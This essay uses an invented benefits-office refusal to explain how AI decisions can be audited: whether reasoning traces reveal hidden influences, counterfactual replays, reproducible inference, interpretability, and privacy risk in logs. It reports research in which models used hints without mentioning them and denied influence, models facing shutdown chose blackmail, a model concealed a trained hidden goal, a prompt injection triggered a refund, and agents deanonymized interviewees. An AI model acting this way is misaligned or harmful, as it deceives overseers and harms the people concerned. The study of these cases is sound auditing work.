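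The evidence doesn't establish Mehta's conclusion that the models see the hints and choose not to report them. The hint was still in the conversation when the model answered the follow-up question, so the model could have found it then even if it had played no part in the first answer. The follow-up question also implied that there was something to notice, and Mehta accepts that this may have inflated the result. In another experiment, Mehta told models to look for hints in questions that contained none, and they reported a hint in 68.2% of 220 trials. The wording was different, so this isn't the error rate of the follow-up question, but it shows how readily models report a hint when prompted.

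The replies about influence are even less reassuring. In Mehta's main experiment, the model followed the hint without mentioning it in 382 trials. Mehta classified the later reply as an admission in 65 of these and as a denial in 317. Since nearly all the models replied that they had noticed a hint, most of the denials were presumably about whether it had influenced them, which is what the woman in the hardship case wants to know.

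A model's explanation of its own output can also be plausible without being true. For example, a Claude model said it had added two numbers by the method taught in schools, although its internal calculation had worked differently. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on such self-explanations, adds that they can vary from run to run and warns against treating any single one as definitive.

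Self-explanations can still carry real information about what a model tends to do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes tests in which some models predicted another model's behavior with and without its explanation. The explanations helped in every case, and those from the best models corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. Reasoning traces led to the same conclusion.

The office could instead instruct the assistant in advance to report anything irrelevant it notices. In Mehta's experiments, a similar instruction made models mention hints far more often, but it also cut their accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7% and raised the share of hints they followed from 29.5% to 53.2%. Mehta suggests the instruction draws the model's attention to the hint. An assistant told to look out for missed appointments might therefore give them more weight.

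### Whether written reasoning counts as an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that nobody should treat a reasoning trace as an explanation without further tests. They base this partly on the evidence from hints and partly on how the models work. A model calculates with many components at once but writes one token at a time, so the text can describe only some of what happened. The model may also have several routes to the same answer. In one example they cite, researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning about the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12.

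They are worried about how people use these texts. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers involving written reasoning presented it as a way to interpret the model, as did 16 of the 42 papers on medicine. They accept that such text can help people communicate with a model and check its work. A doctor can compare a textbook argument for a diagnosis with the patient's symptoms, even if the model really copied the diagnosis from similar cases. But the doctor would not learn about the copying, so they would have no warning that the model might fail on an unusual patient.

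Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a trace can leave out a hint and still be faithful in what it includes, because any short account of a large calculation has to omit something. To support this, they applied other tests to reasoning that had failed the hint test.

One of these measures whether the hint affects the answer through the written reasoning. In an invented example, a model gives the hinted option a probability of 10% without the hint. The researchers add the hint but keep the old reasoning, and the probability rises to 25%, so the hint has a direct effect of 15 points. They then remove the hint and insert the reasoning that the model wrote when it could see the hint, although this reasoning never mentions it. If the probability is now 30%, the reasoning alone has an effect of 20 points. Zaman and Srivastava found that the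 reasoning alone had an effect in many of their tests. In those cases, it influenced the answer and was not just a justification added afterward.

They also sampled many responses to each question. With the professor's hint, one small Google model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts. Zaman and Srivastava consider this a sign that single traces are incomplete. Any one trace could still be unlikely to mention the hint. If each attempt had a 13% chance of mentioning it, 16 attempts would include at least one mention 89% of the time. Two other small models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts made little difference for any of the three when the hint was a data tag or a visual mark.

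The objection shows that a trace can omit the hint without being a fabrication, but it helps the auditor less. If the note about 3 March led the assistant to write a harsher assessment of the bank statement, and that assessment led to the refusal, then the trace was part of the cause. The auditor would still read it and conclude that the problem was the bank statement.

### Tasks that need written reasoning

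The best evidence in favour of reading traces comes from METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) ("CoT" is chain of thought). METR compares a trace to a scratchpad. A model can use a hint like "the answer is B" without writing anything down, so there is no strong reason for the hint to appear in the trace. If a hint takes several steps to work out, the model does better when it writes those steps down, where a reader can see them.

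To test this, METR chose mathematics problems that the models failed in all ten attempts, with whole numbers as answers so that guessing would not help. It then supplied clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, while others were puzzles, such as a programmer's note that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR also measured how well each model could solve the clue without writing anything first. The models often ignored the clues, so METR used a special prompt to make the models use them.

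In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complicated to use without written reasoning. METR found only three of these in which the trace plausibly contained neither the main steps nor a mention of the clue. This standard is looser than Anthropic's, because a trace that attributed the numbers to a dream would still pass if it then included the calculation that the clue required. When METR required traces to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful, even with complicated clues.

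METR also gave the traces to another model, which did not see the clues and had to decide whether the first model had used one. The second model detected 99.3% of the cases in which the first had used a clue, and cleared 96.2% of those in which the first had solved the problem itself. Its detection rate was about 99% even for the simplest clues. The false alarms would matter if cheating were rare. Among 10,000 runs of which 100 used a clue, the detector would flag about 99 of those 100 and about 376 of the others, so only about one alarm in five would be right.

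Other work fits METR's distinction between simple and complicated influences. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites a study by Mirtaheri and Belkin that used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict whether the model would use a hint. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes' predictions were as accurate as those of another model that read the whole trace. With simple hints, much of the outcome may therefore be settled before the reasoning begins.

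Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence at a time from the step-by-step reasoning of 16 models and checked whether the answer changed. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the answer changed 74–88% of the time on five of six tasks. When GPT-5.4 classified film reviews as positive or negative, its answer changed 0.1% of the time, and they call such reasoning decorative. That label may be too harsh in some cases, because removing one sentence doesn't remove a point that the trace makes twice. They also found that Kimi-K2.5 solved far more mathematics problems when it wrote out its reasoning, although removing a single step changed its answer only about 1% of the time. Writing out the reasoning can therefore help a model reach the right answer even if no single sentence explains that answer.

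METR's results are encouraging for investigations like the one into the attack on Hugging Face, because agents that plan an attack over many steps probably have to write much of the plan down. The results are less encouraging for the hardship case, since the assistant doesn't need a long calculation to think less of an applicant who missed an appointment. This influence resembles the simple hints, which models most often leave out of their written reasoning.

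### What a mention or an omission is worth

The hint experiments show how often reasoning mentions a factor that changed the answer. To interpret a trail, the auditor also needs to know how often reasoning mentions factors that made no difference, and the experiments provide much less evidence about that. Mehta's main experiment gives some indication, since the models mentioned the hint and followed it in 899 trials but mentioned it and still answered correctly in 1,331. Some of these models were told to look for hints, but the results still show that a mention is far from proof of influence.

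Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the note about 3 March influenced the recommendation. She assumes that a factor appears in the assistant's reasoning 70% of the time if it mattered and 40% of the time if it did not, since a trace often includes whatever is in the file. Finding the note in the trace would raise her estimate to 64%, and not finding it would lower it to 33%. Either result is useful, but neither comes close to settling whether the note influenced the recommendation.

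The auditor can infer more from some traces than from others. A sentence such as "she missed an appointment, so her need cannot be urgent" uses the note as a reason, while a list of the file's contents only mentions it. A factor's absence from the trace is stronger evidence that it played no part if the assistant could have used it only through a long calculation, such as adding up forty transactions to estimate the woman's income. An omission tells the auditor very little if she has only the final response or a summary.

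Appointments are irrelevant under the office's own rules, so a mention of one in the trace is reason enough for a person to reconsider the application, even if nobody proves that the note caused the refusal. If the trace had not mentioned the appointment, the office still could not honestly assure the woman that it had played no part.

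## Testing what caused an output

The hardship trail records only one run of the assistant, so it can't show whether the note about 3 March, the lone bank statement or chance led to the recommendation. The same file might have produced a recommendation to pay on the next run. Somebody has to run the model again to find out.

### Replay and the counterfactual test

In a replay, the office runs the recorded input through the same model again. In a counterfactual test, it changes one part of the input first, to see whether the output changes.

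For the hardship case, the office would keep entries 1 to 5 exactly as the trail has them, including the file and the rules as the assistant received them. It would let the model write the reasoning trace and the recommendation afresh. If it left the old reasoning in place, the missed appointment would still be in the model's input even after someone had deleted it from the file. Suppose the office runs the complete file 100 times, then deletes the sentence about the appointment and runs the file another 100 times. The results here are invented:

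| File | Refuse | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 71 | 29 |
| Without the sentence on the missed appointment | 22 | 78 |

The difference is 49 percentage points. Another 200 runs would give slightly different figures, so the office also needs to know how far chance could have moved this one. With p₁ = 0.71, p₀ = 0.22 and n = 100 runs in each group, the standard error of the difference is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n) = √(0.00206 + 0.00172) ≈ 0.061

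A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, which gives 0.49 ± 0.12, or about 37 to 61 percentage points. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce a gap that large. If the office had stopped at ten runs of each file and counted seven refusals for one and two for the other, the interval would have been about 12 to 88 points, which is too wide to be much use.

### What the result means for the applicant

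The test shows that the sentence made refusal much more likely for this file, with this model and these instructions. The same results can be used to estimate how likely it is that the sentence caused the woman's own refusal. If 100 pairs of runs used the same random numbers within each pair and differed only in the sentence, 71 of the runs with the sentence would end in refusal. At most 22 of those 71 pairs would also end in refusal without it, so the sentence would make the difference in at least 49 of them, or 69%. The office could fairly tell her that the missed appointment probably kept her from getting a recommendation to pay, but not that it certainly did, or that the caseworker would otherwise have paid.

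Removing part of a prompt can have a large effect even when the model used that part correctly. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) includes an example in which a girl and her mother assemble a 360-piece puzzle at six pieces a minute, and the model must give the time in hours. It answered 1 in all five samples. When the researchers removed the instruction to answer in hours, it usually answered 60, the number of minutes. When they removed the puzzle's size and the rates, it gave small generic numbers of hours. Both parts affected the answer, as they should have. Deleting the electricity bill would presumably change the hardship recommendation too, and that would be appropriate. The note's effect is a problem only because the office's rules give appointments no weight.

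The result also depends on what replaces the sentence. Deleting it leaves a file that doesn't mention appointments, while replacing it with "she attended her appointment on 3 March" adds a point in her favour. The replacement is closer to what she means when she asks whether she lost the money because she missed the appointment. Deletion can also leave a file that no caseworker would write, for instance if a later letter contains an apology for an absence that the file no longer mentions. Since even formatting can change a model's answers, the office should also try a harmless edit of similar length, such as removing an old telephone number. If that only shifts refusals from 71 to 69, the effect of editing the note probably doesn't come simply from changing the text.

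### When two causes act together

Testing one part at a time can mislead when parts of the input interact. Suppose the office also tries the file with three bank statements in place of one, and gets these invented numbers of refusals per 100 runs:

| | One statement | Three statements |
|---|---|---|
| Note in the file | 71 | 24 |
| Note removed | 22 | 18 |

Removing the note cuts refusals by 49 and adding statements cuts them by 47, but making both changes cuts them by only 53, not the sum of 96. The assistant seems to refuse mainly when a file has both a missed appointment and thin evidence, so each change alone appears to account for nearly all of the reduction.

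*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) addresses this problem in agent runs with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result. It averages the effect of each change over every possible order of the changes. Removing the note cuts refusals by 49 if it comes first and by 6 if it comes second, an average of 27.5. Adding the statements cuts them by an average of 25.5, and the two effects now add up to 53. Shah tested the method on an artificial run that failed only if two steps both went wrong. It gave those steps nearly equal shares, 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant third step almost nothing. The number of combinations doubles with each extra part, so a file with ten parts would have 1,024 versions, and in practice the office would have to test a sample of them.

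The table of four numbers is more useful to the woman than the shares, because she can see from it that two more bank statements would probably have got her the payment despite the missed appointment.

Removing a passage can also fail to reveal its influence if another passage gives the same information, because the output may not change. The same information can even come from the model's own training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a page of software documentation that supports the model's answer but gets a low score, because the model had already learned the same fact and answers correctly without the page. If the office deleted the hardship rules and the recommendation stayed the same, the rules might have had no influence, or the model might have learned similar rules in training.

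### Why replays differ

Sampling causes most of the variation between the 71 refusals and the 29 recommendations to pay. Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always take the most likely token, which removes the randomness from sampling but not the rounding differences caused by server load.

In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab showed how much these differences matter by giving a large open-weight model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight giving it as "New York City". After 1,000 tokens there were 80 different versions, and the most common appeared 78 times.

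The lab found that the model's calculation gives identical results every time if the whole batch of requests is the same. This contradicted many engineers' explanation that answers varied because thousands of calculations finish in an unpredictable order on the chips. With the lab's rewritten arithmetic, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the ordinary software took 26 seconds to finish 1,000 short requests, and the lab's improved version took 42.

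Exact replay became much more practical over the following year. vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running models on servers, both added reproducible modes, which were slow at first. *LLM-42* (January 2026) reports that a single request for a reproducible answer slowed its whole batch's output by 56%, and suggests that this may be why operators largely kept such modes for debugging and verification.

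The modes also did not remove every source of variation. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the raw scores a model gives each possible next token. They varied the batch, how the server split up the prompt, whether it processed text all at once or token by token, and whether it reused stored work from an earlier request. Three of the four reproducible set-ups they tried matched every time with a small Llama model, but all four produced mismatches in every kind of test with a small Gemma model. A tiny difference in scores often leaves the chosen token unchanged, so a mismatch does not always mean a different answer. Their own program, whose design they partly proved correct by computer, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but it was slower than the ordinary modes.

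By November, making outputs reproducible slowed generation much less than it had before. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the load altered SGLang's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. The existing reproducible modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings, while their method took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. Other methods keep the standard arithmetic and control how the server groups requests. *CoRun* (2026) reports 15% to 324% more output than the approach that makes the arithmetic itself independent of the batch. *BlockLock* (2026) also uses standard arithmetic, but guarantees matching results only between runs with the same batch size.

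An organisation with its own servers can therefore replay a disputed output exactly at modest cost, provided it switched the feature on beforehand and logged the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices. A benefits office that rents its assistant has to accept whatever setup the provider runs.

The counterfactual test can tolerate this variation because it compares two rates of refusal, as long as both versions of the file face the same conditions. The office should alternate runs with and without the note, so that a busy afternoon affects both groups. Shah similarly reports how often replayed actions match the originals, without promising a match. Exact replay can even mislead here. If the office reruns the complete file 100 times with the same seed and gets 100 identical refusals, it has confirmed its record but still has only one observation.

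### When the model has changed or gone

All these guarantees assume an unchanged model. Qin and colleagues' definition requires the weights, number formats and every relevant part of the platform to stay the same. But by the time of the woman's appeal, the provider may have withdrawn the model or updated it without notice.

Suppose the office runs its test on the successor and counts 30 refusals with the note and 28 without. It has learned that missed appointments have little effect on the new model's recommendations. This is good news for the next applicant but is almost no evidence about the recommendation in dispute. If the model had been updated without notice, the office would not know that it had tested the wrong one, and might tell the woman in good faith that the note had made no difference.

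The office can detect many such changes by running a few invented applications 100 times each per week and looking into any sudden shift in the refusal rate, but this would not bring the old model back. If the office used an open-weight model, it could store a copy alongside the trails. Otherwise it depends on the provider to preserve old versions and let others run them, which OpenAI did not do for the outsiders who investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Without its own copy, the office can only be sure of running a test before the model changes, so for decisions that people often appeal, it makes sense to test a sample of refusals in the week they happen.

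### Rerunning the reasoning from a chosen sentence

Researchers apply the same idea to the reasoning trace. They keep the trace up to a chosen sentence, have the model regenerate the rest many times, and see how the answers change. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this with 20 traces from a small open-weight reasoning model, half of which ended in a wrong answer. They chose mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, because a problem it always solves gives no variation to study.

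For each sentence, they compared two sets of 100 reruns. In the first set, the sentence stays. In the second, the model writes a new sentence in its place, and the researchers count only the reruns in which the replacement has a different meaning. If p(a) is the share of reruns that end in answer a when the sentence stays, and p′(a) is the share when it goes, the sentence's importance is

Σ p′(a) ln(p′(a) / p(a))

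summed over all the answers. This is zero if the sentence makes no difference. If refusals fell from 80% to 40% when the hardship assistant no longer wrote "the evidence of need is weak", that sentence would score about 0.38.

Sentences that set out a plan, or in which the model expressed doubt and backtracked, scored highest. Calculations scored lower, even though they had looked most important in a cruder test that interrupted the model and made it answer immediately. They probably scored lower because once the model has a plan, it will do the calculation anyway, so removing it from the text has little effect.

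When an idea is deleted from a model's reasoning, the model often writes it again a few lines later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore kept removing an idea until it no longer reappeared. In their invented scenario, a company is about to shut down its AI system, which can blackmail the executive responsible. The reasoning traces of four models that chose blackmail included statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which most readers would take to be the motive. These statements stopped reappearing after a handful of attempts, and their importance was only 0.001 to 0.003, which for an even choice between two answers would be a shift of about two to four percentage points. Sentences that planned the blackmail mattered more. Macar and colleagues do not regard this as proof that self-preservation played no part, since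 something can influence a model without appearing in its text. The result is still a good reason not to assume that a stated motive is the real one.

Another experiment by Macar and colleagues is closer to the hardship case. A small open-weight model decided whether to interview candidates for an IT job from résumés that were identical except for the name. The model's reasoning almost never mentions ethnicity or gender in such tests, so a reader of one trace would find only ordinary reasons, such as the candidate being overqualified. The researchers generated 500 traces for each version of each résumé and grouped the sentences by type. The name changed how often the model wrote certain types of sentence, and on average these shifts accounted for 77.5% of the gap in decisions between the Black female and White male versions. The link was statistically significant for only five of the eight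 résumés. Even so, the experiment shows how a bias can work through reasons that seem legitimate, which makes it impossible to detect from a single trace.

A model may rarely solve a problem when it continues from sentence 20 of its reasoning but usually solve it from sentence 40. Such tests limit the length of each continuation, so the model may have improved because it had less left to write, rather than because of a breakthrough in between, as Bulut (2026) points out in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*. The right comparison is with a fresh start that has the same total length limit. Among 178 pairs of a mathematics problem and one of two small models, Bulut found only one in which the earlier reasoning had a value that a fresh start could not match.

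The opposite pattern, in which the answer settles early, is better established. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models often move from passing guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ends. An auditor who concentrates on the closing paragraph of a trace, where the reasons are usually clearest, may be reading the part that had the least effect on the answer.

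Shah uses a similar idea to find the step that committed an agent to a bad outcome. In his example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. When the agent is rerun from an early step, every later step could also change, so even harmless early steps seem to have an effect. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a new attempt still changes the outcome, which in this example is the decision to refund.

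Resampling takes a lot of computing. The traces that Bogdan and colleagues used had 144 sentences on average, so 100 reruns per sentence means more than 14,000 for one trace. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives this computing load as one reason to prefer its own method, which hides or removes parts of a trace and measures the effect on the text already there. Resampling also requires the raw reasoning and the ability to restart the model partway through it, and customers of the current hosted models have neither.

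### Edits that change how the model works

Deleting or altering text in a trace is cheaper than resampling it. Basu and Chakraborty put the cost of their deletion tests at one or two dollars per model and task. But the model might not have written the altered trace itself. The handwritten objections that Macar and colleagues inserted into the blackmail reasoning usually had almost no effect. Objections that the model had produced at the same point had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail.

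Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, studied how such edits can go wrong. They had an open-weight OpenAI model add three-digit numbers step by step, then changed a digit in its working, for instance turning 511 into 611. If the model was relying on its written steps, its next step should have followed the altered number, which happened 39.3% of the time on average. Even when the model only had to copy out the final sum, it ignored the altered figure about half the time.

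When Kang and colleagues let the model continue writing, it usually pointed out the error and corrected it. They therefore suspect that the model normally uses its written steps, rather than producing them mostly for show, and reaches the answer another way when a step looks wrong. If so, the edit changed the process it was meant to measure. The same could happen in the hardship case if someone deleted half a sentence and left the file looking damaged. Edits that leave the file looking ordinary are therefore preferable, though nobody can be sure that an edit looks ordinary to the model.

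### How a model added 36 and 59

Counterfactual tests show how inputs affect outputs, but not how the model gets from one to the other. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an attempt to follow those intermediate steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model. The researchers identified features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how some features activate others between the prompt and the answer.

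Researchers found that a language model adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates the total as somewhere in the nineties. The other works out the last digit, which is 5 because 6 and 9 make 15. Together they give 95. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, adding the units and carrying the 1.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own method for doing the calculations. If so, the model was not lying when it gave the false explanation, because it had no access to the method it had used. The answer was correct and the explanation was clear and convincing, so even a complete log of the exchange would not have suggested that the explanation was wrong.

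The researchers can also run counterfactual tests on the model's internal features. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activates features for Texas and then answers "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer became "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than the presence of the features alone, because it shows that the model was using the intermediate step.

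The method has severe limits. Anthropic says it captures only a fraction of the calculation even for short, simple prompts, and that some of what it shows may come from the tools rather than the model. In 2025, understanding the results for a prompt of tens of words took a few hours of human work, and the woman's file, with its rules and bank statement, would run to thousands of words.

### What other internal measurements can get wrong

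Faster measurements exist, but they are easier to misread. Some researchers train a probe on the model's internal activity to predict early in an attempt whether it will succeed. Bulut rebuilt one such test and scored it by how often the probe ranked a successful attempt above a failed one, with 0.5 equal to guessing. The probe scored 0.849 across all problems after only four tokens, but 0.496 among attempts at the same problem. It had apparently learned to recognise easy problems and could not predict whether a particular attempt would succeed. A probe that predicted the hardship assistant's refusals might likewise recognise weak applications in general without showing what role the note played.

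Different measurements of the same model can also disagree. Kang and colleagues repeated their digit experiment by changing the model's internal values instead of its text. Changes in the middle layers mostly made the model follow the altered number, while changes in earlier or later layers mostly left the original answer in place. A researcher who tested only one layer could have reported either result. Bogdan and colleagues compared resampling with a method that stops later text from drawing on a chosen sentence. The two methods' results were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Some disagreement is expected, because resampling measures a sentence's whole effect and the other method measures only its direct effect.

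Internal measurements are therefore most convincing when they correctly predict the effect of a change, as in the Texas example. Nobody can yet explain a disputed benefits decision to that standard, and even an engineer with access to the model's weights would learn more from 200 reruns.

### Tendencies that come from training

If the office has established that the note raised the chance of refusal, it may then want to know whether the assistant generally treats signs of unreliability as reasons to doubt need. One conversation can't show this, because the refusal could instead reflect a narrow habit about missed appointments or an odd reaction to the wording of this file.

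To tell these apart, the office would have to repeat the counterfactual test on many files, and any one trail could contribute only one. It could take 200 past applications and compare refusals with and without a missed appointment, then do the same with a late form or an unreturned call. If refusals rose consistently in all three comparisons, that would be good evidence of a general tendency.

Asking the model why it produced an output is a poor substitute for testing. Anthropic describes a version of Claude that researchers trained to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting biases in the automated systems that score answers during training. The model tended not to reveal this goal when asked. The researchers found features for the goal inside the model, which is encouraging, but someone had put the goal there and knew what it was.

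Tests can establish that a model has a tendency without showing where the tendency came from. Basu and Chakraborty attribute the large differences between models in their deletion tests to a kind of training that rewards models for reasoning their way to correct answers. But the models come from different companies and differ in many other ways. xAI has not disclosed whether it trained Grok-4's reasoning mode this way, so Basu and Chakraborty classified that model by its behaviour, which makes it weak evidence for a theory about what causes the behaviour.

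A proper test would again be counterfactual. The provider would train the model twice, with and without the suspect material, and compare refusals over many files. This would be extremely expensive for a large model, and no customer could do it. Trinh and colleagues ran a small version by giving open-weight models extra training on a known set of documents, so they could be sure what the models had learned from it. They then applied four existing methods for tracing a response to passages in the prompt. None could reliably show whether the information in a passage had reached the answer from the prompt or from the training.

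## Whose information a trail exposes

To test whether the note about 3 March caused the refusal, the benefits office has to keep the woman's whole file. A usage log would record only that a caseworker opened it. The full trail also contains a month of her bank payments, the size of her electricity debt and her missed appointment. If one of the payments went to a clinic or a solicitor, the trail includes that too, although it had nothing to do with the recommendation.

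A trail can expose information about four parties:

- the user, who writes the prompts;
- third parties, whom the prompts or files mention;
- employees, whose work the trail records;
- the organisation, which has secrets of its own.

In the hardship case, the caseworker is both the user and an employee. The applicant and her sister, whose small loan appears on the applicant's bank statement, are third parties. Neither used the assistant, and the sister has probably never heard of it. The system prompt belongs to the office, and a fraudster who read it might learn how to word an application.

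*IDP-Bench* (2026) uses the term "interdependent privacy" for situations in which one person's choices expose another. Its example is Cambridge Analytica, which collected Facebook data from people who had agreed to take a survey and from their friends, who had not. A chatbot's privacy notice has the same weakness, because the people a user mentions in a prompt don't see it.

### What people tell chatbots

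People often tell chatbots things they would not tell another person because, as participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) explained, the conversation feels private and free of judgement. They also paste in material about other people. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) found this common when a task involved friends, colleagues or clients, and many users copied in whole tables of data for analysis.

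*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to count such disclosures, applied a commercial detector of personal data to samples from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with people who received free access to a chatbot in return for sharing their chats. The detector flagged personal data in over 70% of queries. This overstates real disclosure, since the detector labelled some computer code as web addresses and did not distinguish real people from characters in stories. It also missed sensitive matters that such detectors do not cover, such as drug use and sexual preferences, which came up in almost 15% of queries.

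WildChat's users knew that others would read their chats, which may have affected what they wrote. More recent studies instead use existing ChatGPT histories that people agreed to donate. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) used histories from donors in the United States and four European countries. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) used histories from Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) searched the same donors' chats for health information. All three studies used a language model to label the text.

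| Study | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Karnam and colleagues | About 135,000 conversations from 300 people | Personal data in 35% of conversations and 22% of turns (a prompt and its response) |
| Zaman and Garimella | 1.24 million user messages | Personal information in 34.5% of messages |
| Zaman and Hoque | 179,057 conversations | Personal health information in 21% of conversations |

These figures are rough. When Karnam and colleagues checked the model's labels for personal data, 79% were right. The health figure includes mild cases, such as users giving their age when asking for exercise advice. Zaman and Hoque rated only 3.6% of conversations, or about 6,500, as a high or extreme privacy risk.

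There is little reason to think workplace chats are much safer than these personal histories, though they may differ. In Karnam and colleagues' collection, more than half of the conversations about job searches and drafting emails contained personal data. Locations were the most common type, and information about family and friends was almost as common.

Most of this information does not look like an identifier. Of the messages that Zaman and Garimella flagged, a quarter were about work or education and only 1.5% were about age. Another 1.9%, or about 8,000 messages, contained account credentials such as passwords.

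### What agents add to the record

With an agent, much of the sensitive material comes from the tools rather than the user. *Soei* (2026) examined 45 sessions in which one software developer had worked with AI agents. In 16 of them, a total of 1,326 log entries contained text that looked like passwords or access keys. Only 44 of these entries were the developer's prompts, and the other 1,282 were the agents' messages and the values they passed to tools. A stricter search found 208 near-certain matches but only five different keys, so the agents had copied the same keys repeatedly.

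*SlotGuard* (2026) describes an agent that listed the computer's running programs while fixing a fault. One line of the list included the access key for an AI service, and the key became part of the transcript. The user had not typed the key and might never have noticed it.

Agents that browse the web can also record facts they do not need. *AgentTell* (2026) tested agents on websites that showed a private fact, such as the user's occupation. The agents wrote that fact into their memory in 93.3% of sessions when the task required it and in 25.5% when it did not.

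An auditor who read only the visible answers would badly underestimate how much sensitive data an organisation was storing in the rest of the trail. *AgentLeak* (2026) gave five older models 100 scenarios each and checked their tool inputs and logged reasoning as well as their answers. In over 65% of the scenarios, sensitive data reached a tool or the log while the answer contained none.

Memory features carry personal facts from one conversation into another. Zaman and Hoque's donors had explicitly asked for fewer than 5% of the 7,051 memory entries that ChatGPT had saved for them. In a small test in *FORGETMENOT* (2026), Google's Gemini wrote and sent emails for a user whose details it had in memory. It disclosed 71% of the tested details at least once, including an emergency procedure after a miscarriage, although the conversations about the emails had not mentioned them. A trail of one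 of those conversations would contain medical information that the user had given months earlier for another purpose.

A detailed log is a concern for employees even if it contains no secrets. In *Soei*, five months of the developer's sessions produced 42,398 recorded events. A manager could probably use such a log to work out when the developer started each day, what took longest and which mistakes kept coming back.

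### How harmless details identify someone

De-identification removes names and other direct identifiers, such as addresses and telephone numbers. It protects people poorly when the remaining details fit only one person.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she must tell her employer that she needs time off for fertility treatment. She never gives her name, but over the conversation she mentions three ordinary facts about herself. The numbers below are invented, for a county with 600,000 adults:

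| What she mentions | People who still fit |
|---|---|
| She is a veterinary nurse | 300 |
| She moved from Portugal last year | 6 |
| Her practice treats birds of prey | 1 |

If the practice's website introduces a new nurse from Lisbon, anyone who finds the page can connect her name to the treatment. Software that masks place names would remove "Portugal". Fifty people would then fit the description, if one in six of the county's veterinary nurses works with birds of prey. But the software would probably leave in her question about where to buy salt cod for her grandmother's Christmas recipe, which could still suggest that she is Portuguese.

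Identifying someone from a masked record requires a second source to match it against, but that source doesn't have to be public. If the benefits office masked the applicant's name in the hardship trail, a staff member could still check the office calendar to see who missed an appointment on 3 March. A stranger with a search engine probably couldn't identify her.

### The Anthropic Interviewer transcripts

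In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that its AI tool, Anthropic Interviewer, had conducted with professionals about how they use AI at work. Anthropic had removed some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tried to identify participants among the 125 scientists. One model picked out the 24 interviews that discussed published work. An agent with web search looked for matching publications and rated its confidence in each. Li checked the strongest matches by hand and accepted six. Some were dissertations, which identify the participant because they have only one author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

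The interviewer had asked the scientists to describe a recent project from first idea to final result, and its follow-up questions drew out more detail. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), which also matched six of the scientists, explains how an agent uses such answers. The agent infers the narrow research field from the methods described, finds papers in that field, and rules out authors whose role or dates do not fit.

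In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) ran their own agent on 33 of the scientists. It named 11, and the researchers judged nine of those identifications correct. They argue that a skilled investigator could have used the same clues, and that language models have mainly made the work much cheaper. People who relied on nobody having the time to identify them have therefore lost much of their protection.

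Attempts to identify participants succeeded much less often outside science. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) searched all 1,250 interviews and accepted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs. They found 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews. This rate is probably a better guide to the risk for ordinary office workers than Li's six out of 24, because scientists publish detailed accounts of their work under their own names. No one outside Anthropic can be sure that all 43 matches are correct, since the published data doesn't include participants' names.

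Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews from facts about real people who had identified themselves on Reddit, so that guesses could be checked against known answers. The five best set-ups named the right person in 47–48% of the interviews. Three open-weight models named the right person in 15–28% without searching the web, apparently because they had learned about these people in training. Everyone in the test had a public profile, so the rates would be lower for most people. Professors were the easiest occupation to identify and actors the hardest, perhaps because a research topic may belong to one person, while a large cast shares a film credit.

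The models' own confidence ratings make the threat more practical, because someone with thousands of transcripts could ignore the doubtful guesses and act on the rest. For the six strongest set-ups with web search, 89–97% of the names they gave with high confidence were correct.

### What masking and false details prevent

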